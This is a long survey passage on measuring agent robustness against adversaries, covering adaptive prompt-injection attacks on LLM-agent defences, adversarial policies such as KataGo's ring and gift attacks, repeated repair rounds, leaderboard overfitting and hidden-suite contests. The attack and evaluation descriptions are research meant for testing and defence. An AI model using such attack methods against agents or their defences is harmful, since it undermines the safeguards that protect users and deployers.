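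An adaptive attack sometimes does worse than a fixed one. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tests Progent, a defence that operates outside the language model. A standard attack succeeded 4.2% of the time, and one adapted to Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. Progent's developers had reported similarly low rates. But the adapted attack was a single hand-written template, tried on one weak model, and the researchers acknowledge that it may simply have been a poor attack.

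*AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that searches for new injections against each defence, also sometimes did worse than the stored attack. Most of these cases involved weak defences, against which blunt commands already worked well and subtler ones did slightly worse. The search started from known attacks but had to return a newly written one. If it could have returned a known attack unchanged, it could never have done worse than the best of them. Against defences that had stopped the stored attacks, the search usually did better.

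A trained attacker can also fail to start learning, as one did in chess. *RAISED* (2026) presents a method for training agents to resist injections. The paper also tests the finished agent against an automated attacker, but the attacker received no signal about which attempts were more promising. The paper does not count this failure as evidence of robustness and claims only that the agent resists attacks written in advance.

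The developers of a defence usually have less reason than outsiders to keep looking for a successful attack, so their favourable results need extra care. The results of He and colleagues, *Defense-as-Skill* and *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) all come from developers testing their own work. The defence in *Composable Trust* blocked 94% of stored injections, and attackers who knew how it worked did only modestly better. They sometimes changed the task or the format of an answer, but all twelve of their attempts to authorise an action failed. Those failures would be weak evidence on their own, since an attack that works one time in ten would fail twelve times in a row more than a quarter of the time. *Composable Trust* also provides stronger evidence, a proof that untrusted text can't authorise an action in its design, whoever writes the text.

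## What happens when developers train against known adversaries

A developer who sees a stored adversary beat an agent will normally try to fix the agent, most obviously by training it against that adversary until it stops losing. The agent's score on the suite then improves, but the score is no longer good evidence of how the agent would do against adversaries outside the suite. If the improvement doesn't carry over to new adversaries, the agent has overfitted to the suite. Developers can also overfit without this training, by releasing whichever version scores best on the suite.

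### How a perfect score can hide most of the problem

Suppose that there are 100 possible weaknesses and that an agent has 30 of them. Its developer has a suite of 20 adversaries, each of which probes for a different one of the 100. If the developer chose the suite without knowing the agent, it will find on average

20 × 30/100 = 6 weaknesses

The developer repairs all six weaknesses. The agent now gets a perfect score on the suite but still has 24 weaknesses, all among the 80 possible ones that the suite doesn't probe. Since 24 out of 80 is 30%, an adversary from outside the suite is exactly as likely to succeed as before.

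This assumes that each repair fixes one weakness and nothing else. An agent that learns to avoid one trap may also learn to avoid similar ones. Let c be the chance that a single repair also removes any given weakness outside the suite. If these chances are independent, then after six repairs

weaknesses left = 24 × (1 − c)^6

An attacker needs to find only one of the w remaining weaknesses. An attacker who tries the 80 unprobed possibilities in random order needs 81/(w + 1) tries on average to find the first. The table shows the results for four values of c.

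| Chance c that a repair carries over | Weaknesses left | Share of the 80 that still work | Attacker's average number of tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 30% | 3 |
| 5% | 18 | 22% | 4 |
| 10% | 13 | 16% | 6 |
| 25% | 4 | 5% | 16 |

The suite score is perfect in every row. In the last row, the repairs have removed most of the hidden weaknesses and made the attacker's search about five times as long, but an attacker that searches long enough still succeeds. Repairs can also do damage, as happened with the patch that stopped KataGo from passing early. If each of the six repairs created one new weakness outside the suite and fixed none there, the agent would again have 30 weaknesses and still score perfectly on the suite.

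To measure c, a developer needs an adversary that wasn't used in the repair, so the suite alone isn't enough. Researchers have run this test on simulated robots, Go programs and two small games.

### A robot that learned to resist one opponent

Gleave and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid, which has to run past a blocker, against an adversary that had been beating it. The adversary had won about 87% of their games by lying on the ground in contorted positions, which made the runner fall over without being touched. After the runner's training, the adversary won only about 10%.

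They then froze the repaired runner and trained a new adversary against it by the same method. The new adversary won at least as often as the first one had before the repair. It also beat the original runner, so the weakness it exploited probably existed before the repair.

The first adversary won by confusing the runner from a distance, though, while the second won by lying where the runner would trip over it. Gleave and colleagues took this as a sign that the repair had blocked attacks that rely on confusion. They suggested that training against a growing pool of adversaries might protect an agent more broadly, but one round of repair on one simulated robot was not enough to show this.

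### KataGo's repairs from 2022 to 2024

KataGo provided a larger test because its main developer, David Wu, began repairing it soon after Wang and colleagues published the ring attack. In this attack, an adversary surrounds and captures a large ring of KataGo's stones. From December 2022, 0.08% of the games KataGo played against itself started from hand-written positions based on the attack. The share grew to a few tenths of a percent as Go players online found other ring positions that KataGo misjudged.

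Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) report in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that the repaired program never lost to the original ring adversary, which had prompted the repair. They then fine-tuned that adversary by continuing its training against the repaired program. The fine-tuning raised its win rate from 0% to 92% and used 8% as much compute as the defence.

Tseng and colleagues don't state how much KataGo was searching when it lost 92% of its games. This matters because KataGo's results depend on how much it searches, measured in visits, the positions it examines before each move. They estimate that with 64 visits, the KataGo network of December 2023 already plays better than any human.

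They do give visit counts for their individual attacks. The table shows how four networks performed at 4,096 visits against ring adversaries fitted to them or to their recent predecessors.

| KataGo network | Adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits |
|---|---|
| June 2022, before any repair | 97% |
| May 2023 | 47% |
| December 2023 | 65% |
| May 2024 | 75% |

All three repaired networks did better than the unrepaired one, but the later two did no better than the first despite longer training on ring positions. The adversaries differ from row to row, so the rise from 47% to 75% doesn't mean that KataGo was getting weaker. More search helped the December 2023 network considerably, and its adversary won only 27% of games at 65,536 visits.

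The December 2023 network also had a weakness unrelated to rings. Tseng and colleagues found it by further training an early version of the ring adversary that had not yet learned the ring attack, hoping it would explore other strategies. It learned what they call the gift attack and won 91% of games at 512 visits, after training with 6% as much compute as KataGo.

In this attack, the adversary arranges its stones so that capturing two of KataGo's stones will save a group that would otherwise almost certainly have died. KataGo needlessly offers the two stones, and the adversary captures them. KataGo then needs to take one stone back immediately, but doing so would recreate an earlier board position, which the rules forbid. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network even receives a signal marking the moves that the rule makes illegal.

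The gift attack becomes much less effective above about 1,024 visits. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about these experiments, KataGo's developer describes the weakness as a blind spot only two or three moves deep, which a little extra search can correct. The developer also found that older KataGo networks misevaluated the same positions, so this weakness too probably predates the repairs.

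In February 2024, Wu added positions from both new attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the ring adversary that had won 65% of games at 4,096 visits was winning 3%. The gift adversary, which had won 91% at 512 visits, lost all 200 games. The ring adversary also declined faster than its predecessor had after the first repair.

Tseng and colleagues responded with another ring adversary, which builds a larger, oblong ring. It won 56% of games against the May 2024 network even at 65,536 visits. They had stopped its training while it was still improving, because games against an opponent that searches deeply take a lot of computing.

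People could also use some of these attacks. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the team's Go expert needed more than 20 attempts to copy the December 2023 ring attack at 512 visits. The larger ring worked on the third attempt against the same network at 4,096 visits. The expert managed the gift attack only at 1 visit and failed at 256 and 512.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

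KataGo's developer had repaired one or two attacks at a time, using a tiny share of the training games. Tseng and colleagues wanted to know whether a developer who gave robustness a higher priority could keep going until no attacks were left. They started with the unrepaired 2022 network and the original ring adversary and alternated between two steps:

1. They trained KataGo until its win rate against the latest adversary stopped rising. It played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of that adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its ordinary skill.
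2. They froze the repaired network and fine-tuned the adversary against it.

The adversary's final training run, in the ninth round, was for testing only, and KataGo never practised against the result.

Within each round, KataGo soon won more than 95% of its games against the latest adversary at 256 visits, though it rarely reached 100%. It also kept beating the adversaries from earlier rounds. Tseng and colleagues suggest this was because its training data still included games from all previous rounds. By the end, KataGo could beat all the adversaries it had trained against, so a suite made up of them would have shown almost no weakness.

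They tested the final network against the ninth-round adversary and two others, which they trained separately without using any networks from the earlier rounds. One of the two leaves many of its own stones in atari (open to immediate capture). The other passes on its first few moves. The table gives their win rates.

| New adversary | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
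| Ninth round | – | 59% | 42% |
| Atari | 81% | 4% | – |
| Passing | 91% | 5% | – |

The atari adversary used less than 5% as much compute as the network it beat. When the opponent plays at 512 visits, the two sides search about equally, since the adversaries examine 600 positions per move. To check whether the adversaries needed this much search to win, Tseng and colleagues reduced it to 64 positions per move. The atari and passing adversaries and the earlier gift adversary still won between 55% and 91% of their games against opponents at 512 visits.

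At 4,096 visits, the ninth-round adversary won more than half of its games against the final network, and it won 42% with sixteen times as much search. The two separately trained adversaries almost always lost at 4,096 visits, so a developer who had tested only with them could have wrongly concluded that the network was safe at that depth.

All three use rings, as did every adversary in the nine rounds. They differ in the size and position of the ring and especially in the group of stones inside it. These differences hardly matter to a person, who can defend against any of the attacks by capturing the inner group in time. For KataGo, each variation was a partly new problem. In the same comment, its developer says this is because rings seldom arise when KataGo plays itself, so it has too little experience to learn them well and has many separate flaws. Any one adversary settles on one or two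 of these flaws and never discovers the rest. This matches the repair example with a low value of c.

The experiment may understate what nine rounds of training against stronger adversaries could achieve. Training strong adversaries took so much compute that those from rounds five to eight were trained against KataGo at no more than 64 visits. Tseng and colleagues doubt that KataGo learned much from training against such weak adversaries.

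### Changing the network instead

Another possibility was that the flaw came from the network's design and that no amount of training would remove it. KataGo's network was convolutional, which means that it processes the board by combining information from small neighbouring areas. This makes a ring hard to recognise, because a ring is defined by how distant parts connect. In a comment on *Go has been un-solved*, KataGo's developer put the odds above 70% that the flaw came from this design combined with a shortage of examples. A simple local method of judging a group would be right more than 99.9% of the time, so training did little to push the network towards a better one.

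Tseng and colleagues tested the idea by training a transformer to play Go from scratch. Transformers, which language models also use, can directly relate any two parts of the board. Tseng and colleagues estimated that the program reached the level of top professionals at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professional players. They had not trained it against any ring adversary.

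The original ring adversary won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits without further training. After fine-tuning, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. The weakness therefore does not require a convolutional design. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training causes it, since a program that plays only against itself is unlikely to explore unusual positions. Their transformer had 16 layers, and they can't rule out that a much deeper one would do better.

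The question now matters in practice because KataGo uses transformers too. *Transformers are here*, an announcement by AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, reports that KataGo released a major new transformer design in 2026 and that it misreads complicated fights less often. KataGo is also still being trained, and the 2026 release notes for version 1.16.5 include a request for volunteers to donate computing time. The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, so their win rates don't apply to the current program. Their transformer result is a reason not to assume that the new design has solved the problem, but showing that it hasn't would require training an adversary against the new network.

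### Were the repairs worth it?

The defender did have an advantage in computing. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), the longer version of the same paper, lists the computing used to train every network in GPU-days, the work that one V100 graphics chip does in a day. The nine repairs took 282 GPU-days in total, and the nine new attacks took 5,114, about 18 times as much. In the fourth round, KataGo needed 8 GPU-days to learn to resist the latest adversary. Training the next adversary took 1,195, although poor choices of practice opponents wasted about a third of that.

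These figures put the low percentages for the attackers in a different light. The 8% for the fine-tuned ring adversary appears to be

1,448 / 18,412 ≈ 8%

where 1,448 GPU-days is the fine-tuning since the original adversary and 18,412 is everything that KataGo's training run used from the start of the repairs until May 2024. Nearly all of the 18,412 went on ordinary self-play. If 0.3% of it went on ring positions, the repair itself cost around 55 GPU-days, far less than the attack.

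The 5% for the atari adversary also counts all of KataGo's original training as part of the defender's compute. If only the nine repairs and the adversaries used for them are counted, the share is about 21%. Both ways of counting are legitimate. The low percentages show that an attacker can undo a program's advantage with a small fraction of the compute spent on it. Stopping a particular attack also takes little compute once somebody has found it, as the GPU-days show.

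The repairs made new attacks harder to find when KataGo searched deeply, but gave no visible protection when it searched little. At 256 visits, the atari adversary was winning more than 60% of its games after 500 GPU-days of training, sooner than the original ring adversary had learned to beat the unrepaired network. At 4,096 visits, the original adversary eventually won 97% of its games against the unrepaired network, while the atari adversary levelled off at 4% against the repaired one after 1,401 GPU-days. According to a summary quoted in the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, new attacks took more compute than attacks on an undefended KataGo, but this is true only for deep search.

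Even the 4% figure may not hold if the atari adversary trains for longer. The original ring adversary made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days, then suddenly found a strategy that worked at high visits. Tseng and colleagues say they can't tell whether the atari adversary had reached its limit or was about to make a similar jump.

The repaired programs were judged on whether they avoid blunders that a person would not make, how much computing it takes to train a successful adversary, and how quickly extra search overcomes an attack. The repairs brought some progress on the last two but failed completely on the first, because the programs still made blunders, all of which an amateur can avoid virtually every time.

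Training an agent against published attacks is worthwhile because it stops anyone from reusing them, but a good result against those attacks is no evidence that the agent is safe against the next one. Tseng and colleagues still think that a Go program might become fully robust by training against a large enough collection of attacks. Finding that many attacks takes too many resources, so they recommend research into more efficient ways of generating varied adversaries.

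### Practising against many opponents from the start

A developer can train an agent against many opponents at once, as in AlphaStar's league, instead of repairing it after training. In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) measured how much the number of opponents affects an agent's exploitability. Each agent trained against a population of opponents that were also learning. These opponents had the same design and goal and differed only in their random starting points. Czempin and Gleave then froze each agent and trained new adversaries against it, so their results measure protection against unfamiliar attacks.

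Czempin and Gleave used two simple zero-sum games. In one of them, Laser Tag, two players move around a grid and score by hitting each other with a beam of light. Agents that had trained by self-play for 25 million steps lost their advantage to a new adversary after it had trained for fewer than 15 million steps on average. Czempin and Gleave also trained agents against populations of 20, 40, 60 and 80 opponents. Adversaries generally needed more steps when the population was larger, and they needed almost twice as many against agents trained with 80 opponents as against self-play agents.

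Each of the 80 opponents trained for as long as the agent itself, so this protection took 81 times the agent's own training steps in total. It nearly doubled the number of training steps the attacker needed. Adversaries that kept training still beat these agents eventually, so the extra practice delayed the attack without preventing it, as in the repair example.

Training against known adversaries worked much better in the second game, Simple Push. One player knows which of two landmarks is the real target, and the other has to work it out by watching. Training the second player against two opponents made it clearly more robust than self-play did. New adversaries had to train for at least as long as that player had before they did better against it than its training opponents. Using 4, 8 or 16 opponents did not improve robustness further.

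Czempin and Gleave think the difference comes from the number of broad strategies each game allows. Simple Push has only a handful, so two opponents may cover most of them, while Laser Tag allows more variation. If they are right, the number of opponents a developer needs depends more on how many different ways there are to play a game than on its size. Negotiation between language-model agents probably allows a great many strategies, although nobody has measured this in the same way.

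### The cost in ordinary play

Training against adversaries can make an agent worse against other opponents. When Gleave and colleagues retrained their runner only against the adversary, it could no longer get past an ordinary blocker. Training against both largely prevented this, but the ordinary blocker still won 57% of games, up from just under half before the retraining.

The KataGo network that went through nine rounds also lost some strength. The unrepaired network beat it in 66% of their games when both used 4,096 visits of search, though Tseng and colleagues estimate that the weakened network was still far stronger than any human. In Go, this loss is avoidable in principle, because perfect play is both as strong and as robust as possible.

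In mixed-motive games, an agent that has practised against exploiters may treat honest partners as exploiters too and miss out on cooperation. The same problem arises in driving, where the best response to a hostile car may be a poor way to treat normal traffic. Czempin and Gleave describe earlier researchers who handled this by training a driving program against several cars that tried to cause avoidable collisions, and adding a penalty that kept the program close to its original driving style.

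## Can secrecy and renewal keep a fixed suite informative?

A developer can't train an agent against adversaries that nobody outside the testing team has seen. Makers of fixed suites can therefore keep their adversaries secret, limit what developers learn from each test, and replace the adversaries from time to time. Melting Pot has a weaker safeguard because its bots are public and developers agree not to train against them.

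These precautions make it much harder to train on the suite. But a suite can mislead even when nobody trains on it, because developers also use test scores to choose which agent to release.

### Choosing among equally weak agents

Suppose that a developer has 20 candidate agents and that each would lose to 20% of all the adversaries anyone might build. The developer tests them on a hidden suite of 25 adversaries and releases the one with the fewest losses. A typical candidate loses to 5 of the 25, but some are luckier. Let P(k) be the chance that a candidate loses to more than k adversaries. If the outcomes are independent, the best-looking candidate loses on average to

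P(0)^20 + P(1)^20 + P(2)^20 + … ≈ 0.93 + 0.57 + 0.13 + … ≈ 1.6 adversaries

Each term is the chance that all 20 candidates lose to more than k adversaries. The released agent therefore appears to lose to 6.5% of adversaries, but the true figure is 20%. Secrecy made no difference, because the developer used only the scores. The table shows how the result depends on the number of candidates and the size of the suite.

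| Candidates | Adversaries in the suite | Apparent loss rate of the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 20% |
| 20 | 25 | 6.5% |
| 200 | 25 | 2% |
| 20 | 100 | 13% |
| 20 | 1,000 | 18% |

Real candidates differ in quality, so part of a winner's good score is usually deserved. But real adversaries also resemble one another, so a suite of 25 behaves like a smaller one. The remedy is to test the chosen agent on adversaries that played no part in the choice. In the example, the agent would lose to about 5 of 25 new adversaries.

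### Rationing what developers learn

Statisticians have studied the same problem in reused test data. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst predicting labels that were coin flips, so no method can be expected to be right more than half the time on new cases. The analyst had 10,000 training cases and 10,000 test cases, each with 10,000 random measurements, and kept measurements that happened to correlate with the label in the same direction in both sets. A classifier built from 500 of them scored over 63% on the test cases.

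Their solution is a reusable holdout, a program that stands between the analyst and the hidden test cases. One version, Thresholdout, works as follows:

1. The analyst submits a classifier, and the program computes its average score on the training cases and on the hidden cases.
2. If the two scores are close, the program returns the training score. The analyst learns only that the hidden score is similar.
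3. If they are further apart than a slightly randomised threshold, the program returns the hidden score with some random noise added, and deducts one from a budget.
4. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

With enough hidden cases, every answer given before the budget runs out is very likely to be within a chosen margin of the classifier's true average. The number of cases required grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions, so analysts can ask a great many questions as long as few of them reveal overfitting. Thresholdout prevented the false 63% result in the simulation, although its settings were looser than the proof requires.

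Dwork and colleagues also describe SparseValidate, which answers yes-or-no questions and limits how many of those answers can report a failed check. A tester could use it to tell developers whether an agent loses to more than 10% of the hidden adversaries, without giving the exact figure.

In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) propose a simpler rule for contest leaderboards. A team's published score changes only when a new submission beats its previous best by more than a fixed step. The table shows what a team would see if the step were 5 percentage points and the leaderboard rounded scores to the nearest 5.

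| Submission | Actual loss rate on the hidden test | Loss rate the team sees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 20% |
| 2 | 17% | 20% |
| 3 | 14% | 15% |
| 4 | 19% | 15% |
| 5 | 11% | 15% |

The team can't tell that its second submission was better than its first, so it can't build on small differences that may be due to luck. There is also a limit to how much the team can learn, however often it submits, because a loss rate can fall by 5 points only about 20 times.

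Blum and Hardt prove that the published score probably stays close to the true loss rate of the team's best submission. For k submissions, n test cases, step η and sampling error ε, they show that

chance of an error above ε + η ≤ exp(−2ε²n + (1/η + 2) × log(4k/η) + 1)

Suppose a team makes 100 submissions, and η and ε are both 5 percentage points. The organisers would need about 40,000 independent test cases to be 95% sure that the error is at most 10 points, but Melting Pot 2.0 has only about 250 scenarios.

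The formula is pessimistic because it covers a team trying its best to exploit the leaderboard. But *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a vulnerability in the Ladder that leads to severe overfitting when there are few test cases. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of cases needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant controls.

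Limiting feedback also removes one of the main advantages of a fixed library, because a developer who sees only a rounded score doesn't learn which adversary beat the agent, or how.

### Test sets that survived heavy use

In practice, popular test sets have remained more informative than the theory might suggest. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new ImageNet test set after the original had been heavily used for almost ten years. They collected 10,000 images from the same website and a similar period, and had workers check them under the original instructions. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the classifiers' ranking hardly changed.

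| Classifier | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1% | 65.3% | 30 | 30 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Each extra point of accuracy on the old images went with an extra 1.11 points on the new ones. If researchers had been fitting their classifiers to the old images, recent classifiers should have gained little on the new ones. Recht and colleagues therefore attribute the lower accuracy on the new images to those images being slightly harder, though they can't rule out overfitting that reduces every classifier's accuracy by about the same amount.

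They also tried other ways of choosing among correctly labelled images. Average accuracy was 14 points higher when they chose the images that the most workers had recognised than when they matched the original mix. Even when the makers of a replacement suite closely follow the old procedure, a small detail in how they select test cases can shift every score, so a drop after renewal doesn't prove that developers had overfitted.

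Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, avoided this difficulty by studying 120 contests on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. Kaggle normally splits each test set at random into a public part, on which contestants see their scores throughout the contest, and a private part, which decides the final ranking. Roelofs and colleagues found little sign of overfitting to the public part, even in a contest with 35,247 submissions. Among the top tenth of submissions in the most popular contests, public and private scores differed by about one percentage point at most.

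Of the 34 contests scored by simple accuracy, five had larger gaps. One had not split its data properly, and the other four had very little independent test data. For example, one of those four had about 4,000 test cases, but they came from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test cases as a reasonable minimum.

*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives two reasons why reusing test data does so little harm. Many classifiers make similar predictions, so testing another one adds less risk of overfitting to the test data than it seems. Researchers also tend to publish only clear improvements, which has a similar effect to the Ladder.

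Overfitting still happens. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a contest on detecting Higgs bosons in physics data, in which one team adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. The team was first on the public leaderboard but finished eighth. *MLE-bench* (2024), which tests AI agents on past Kaggle contests, uses the private leaderboards because submissions sometimes overfit to the public ones. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) looked for a related problem in automatic tuning, where settings that look better on validation data turn out worse on new data. About 40% of the tuning runs showed some sign of it.

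### Why adversaries are a harder case

The reassuring results come from tests with thousands of independent cases, and adversary suites are much smaller. Playing more games against each adversary doesn't solve this, just as 4,000 recordings from seven people provide little information about an eighth. A suite of 50 adversaries has at most 50 independent cases, even if each plays the agent 1,000 times.

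Image tests also report an average, while a tester worried about exploitation needs to know the worst result. Suppose an agent wins 90% of its games against 24 stored adversaries and 20% against the 25th. If the developer fixes only that last matchup, the average rises from 87.2% to 90%, but the worst result rises from 20% to 90%. On a test of 10,000 images, correcting a single mistake adds only 0.01 percentage points. To raise an image score substantially, developers therefore have to fix many mistakes, which usually takes a more general improvement.

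The Ladder offers little protection here. It hides small gains because they may be luck, but it would still report a jump from 20% to 90%. Thresholdout is also a poor fit. Its noise is meant to hide the small effect that one test case has on an average, but a single adversary can determine the worst result.

Finally, Recht and colleagues tried to make their new images resemble the old ones, but a real attacker has no reason to choose an attack that resembles those in the suite. Even a hidden suite that never leaks supports conclusions only about the kinds of adversary its makers thought to include. Before 2022, a secret collection of hand-written attacks on KataGo would probably not have included the ring attack, so KataGo could have passed the test without any leak and still been vulnerable to that attack.

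### The Melting Pot Contest

Two contests have tested agents against hidden co-players in mixed-motive games. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 contest, which used four Melting Pot games and limited feedback in stages.

| Phase | Scenarios | What teams could do | Teams taking part | Teams above the best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 22 public | Study the bots and submit twice a day | 73 | 8 |
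| Practice | 12 hidden | Revise their agents after seeing scores | 23 | 8 |
| Final | 51 hidden | Choose up to three earlier submissions | 23 | 8 |

In each phase, eight teams beat the best baseline, but they may not have been the same eight, so these counts don't show how far any team's score fell. Teams had also already received scores on almost a quarter of the hidden test, because the 12 practice scenarios came from the final 51. Each team's result was the best of up to three submissions, which is a small version of the selection problem above.

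The winning team used no machine learning. It wrote separate rules for each game and refined them by watching how they performed. In Territory: Rooms, where players claim walls and can eliminate one another, its agents opened every game with the same sequence of turns and beam shots. They could then identify any neighbour that did anything else as one of the organisers' bots and try to eliminate it. Agents from rookie, another of the top six teams, also recognised one another by their opening moves in this game. In Clean Up, some agents lined up to identify their teammates, prompted the bots to start cleaning the river, and then did nothing but pick apples.

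 In Clean Up, some agents lined up to identify their teammates, prompted the bots to start cleaning the river, and then only picked apples.

None of this required any knowledge of the hidden bots. Teams knew that every scenario, public or hidden, would mix their own agents with the organisers' bots, and that only their own agents' rewards would count. Keeping the bots secret therefore didn't stop teams from fitting their agents to the format of the test.

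Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that the leading entries overfitted despite the hidden scenarios. High-scoring teams often left the bots badly off, and the top two did well in some games but very poorly in others. The organisers concluded that they should have used more varied scenarios, ranked teams on each game separately, and measured how the agents affected everyone else.

### The Concordia Contest

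The 2024 successor tested language-model agents in written situations such as haggling over fruit or deciding whether to join a strike. All the agents ran on the same small model, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and the teams wrote the code around it. They could test an agent on public scenarios once a day for two months. The organisers then scored the final agents from 25 teams on 14 hidden scenarios.

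Several participants reported markedly higher scores in development than in the final test, which *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* treats as a possible sign of overfitting. These reports don't establish how large the gap was. As with the new ImageNet images, the lower scores could also reflect a harder test, because some of the hidden scenarios included co-players that were not inclined to cooperate.

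The organisers then had the five best agents and a baseline agent play one another. The table compares their ranks in the two rounds, using Elo ratings.

| Agent | Rank on the hidden scenarios (of 26) | Rank against one another (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| in2ai_megamind | 1 | 6 |
| fluffy_fluffyagent | 2 | 2 |
| SSCT_super_agent | 3 | 4 |
| taehun_cgcal | 4 | 1 |
| hgyun_loss_aversion_agent | 5 | 3 |
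| rational_agent (baseline) | 16 | 5 |

Only 26 rating points had separated the top five, so some change in their order was likely, as it was among the best ImageNet classifiers. But the leader, which had been 111 points ahead of the baseline, finished behind it. So a hidden suite may identify a group of good agents without showing which of them will do best with different co-players.

### Drawing new adversaries for every test

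The Concordia organisers varied five basic situations by changing the time, place and number of players. A tester could automate this and generate new scenarios for every test, so developers would have no answers to memorise.

Fresh scenarios don't remove the selection problem, however. If each of the 20 equally weak candidates faced its own random draw of 25 adversaries, the one with the best score would still lose to only 1.6 of them on average. Separate draws also make comparisons less fair, since one agent may get easier opponents. It is better to give all candidates the same new set, and then test the chosen agent on another set.

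If the generator only varies the setting of five situations, developers can fit their agents to those situations too, much as the Melting Pot teams fitted theirs to the contest format. A generator that searches for whatever works against each agent, as AutoDojo does for prompt injections, avoids this but is no longer a fixed suite.

A suite that reports worst-case results needs new adversaries much more often than an image test needs new images. ImageNet still ranked classifiers well after almost a decade, but a single published adversary can become almost useless within months. This happened to one ring adversary after KataGo trained on positions from its attack.

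Retired adversaries are still useful for checking that old weaknesses have not returned, and publishing them gives developers detailed feedback that they cannot get from a secret test.

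## Can results from separately trained adversaries be trusted and compared?

Retraining avoids the leaks and overfitting that affect fixed suites. But when a new adversary fails to beat an agent, the score doesn't show whether the agent is sound or the adversary's training went badly.

The same doubt affects comparisons. Call the gap between an adversary's result and the best response's the adversary's shortfall. Then

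measured weakness = exploitability − shortfall

If two adversaries fall short of their agents' true exploitability by the same amount, the agents' ranking is right even when both figures are far too low. Unequal shortfalls can reverse the ranking. Suppose agent A has an exploitability of 0.5 and agent B 0.4, and the shortfalls are 0.3 and 0.1. A then measures 0.2 and B 0.3, so the more exploitable agent looks safer. A fixed suite has shortfalls too, because its best adversary may suit one agent more than another, but at least both agents have faced the same opponents.

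### Local best response in poker

Poker is a clear example because researchers can fit an adversary to any program with little compute. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduced this method, called local best response. It is the hand-built search that won almost the maximum from the agent that always calls.

The adversary has access to the agent's betting rule, so after each bet it can work out how likely the agent is to hold each of the 1,326 possible pairs of cards. It then looks one move ahead and assumes that nobody bets again afterwards. When it has nothing to call,

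value of a bet = f × pot + (1 − f) × (w × (pot + bet) − (1 − w) × bet)

where f is the chance that the agent folds and w is the adversary's chance of winning if it doesn't. Suppose the pot holds 100 chips, a bet of 100 would make the agent fold 60% of the time, and the adversary would win 30% of the remaining hands. The bet is worth 60 + 0.4 × (60 − 70) = 56 chips. If the adversary would win 48% of the time without betting, checking is worth only 48, so it bets.

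The top three programs in the 2016 computer poker contest finished within 0.024 big blinds per hand of one another. Lisý and Bowling ran an adversary, local best response, against two of them, Slumbot and Act1, and it won more than 3 big blinds per hand from each. Folding every hand would have lost only 0.75. The programs' losses prove that both were highly exploitable, even if the adversary was flawed.

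Comparing the programs is harder because the results depended on what the adversary could do. The table shows the adversary's winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand. The last column is for a research program that distinguishes every possible hand but considers only a few bet sizes, and that played with half as many chips as the others.

| Adversary's options | Slumbot | Act1 | Full-card program |
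|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call | 522 | 407 | −424 |
| Also bet the pot or everything, in the last two of four rounds | 4,020 | 2,597 | −536 |
| 56 bet sizes, in all rounds | 763 | 2,429 | 1,607 |
| 56 bet sizes, in the last two rounds | 3,763 | 3,302 | 2,403 |

With 56 bet sizes in every round, Slumbot looks three times as safe as Act1, but Act1 looks safer in the other three rows. The adversary won much less from Slumbot when it could bet in all rounds than when it had to wait before betting. Extra options can't lower the winnings of a true best response, which could ignore them, but they lowered this adversary's winnings because it takes whatever bet looks best at the moment.

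Its play against the agent that always calls shows the problem. The best response waits for all the cards and then bets everything on the better half of its hands, winning three-quarters of those bets. With 200 big blinds at stake, it earns

1/2 × (3/4 − 1/4) × 200 = 50 big blinds per hand

Local best response won 34 when it could bet in every round, because it bet everything as soon as it was the favourite. It won 49 when it could bet only in the last two rounds. Timbers and colleagues criticise the method for this sensitivity to when it can bet.

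The full-card program shows how a failed adversary can give false reassurance. The adversary lost money in the first two rows, so the program looked unexploitable. An exact best response limited to the program's own few bet sizes would have won 90 instead of losing 536. With more bet sizes, even local best response won 2,403.

Each figure is a valid lower bound on exploitability, so the highest number in a column is its best summary. By that measure, Act1 was less exploitable than Slumbot, although Slumbot had beaten it in the contest. But the two highest numbers are only 718 apart, and changing the adversary's options moved some results by more than 3,000, so a better adversary could easily reverse this order.

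### Exploiters in Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory but need one another's help to win. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020) trains agents for the version without negotiation. One of its methods, IBR, trains against the latest version of the agent. Two others, FPPI-1 and FPPI-2, are forms of fictitious play.

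The exploitability test plays one adversary against six frozen copies of an agent. Each turn, the adversary samples some possible moves for itself and a few combinations of moves the six copies might make. It then picks the move that leads to the best positions on average, according to a value network that estimates each player's chances.

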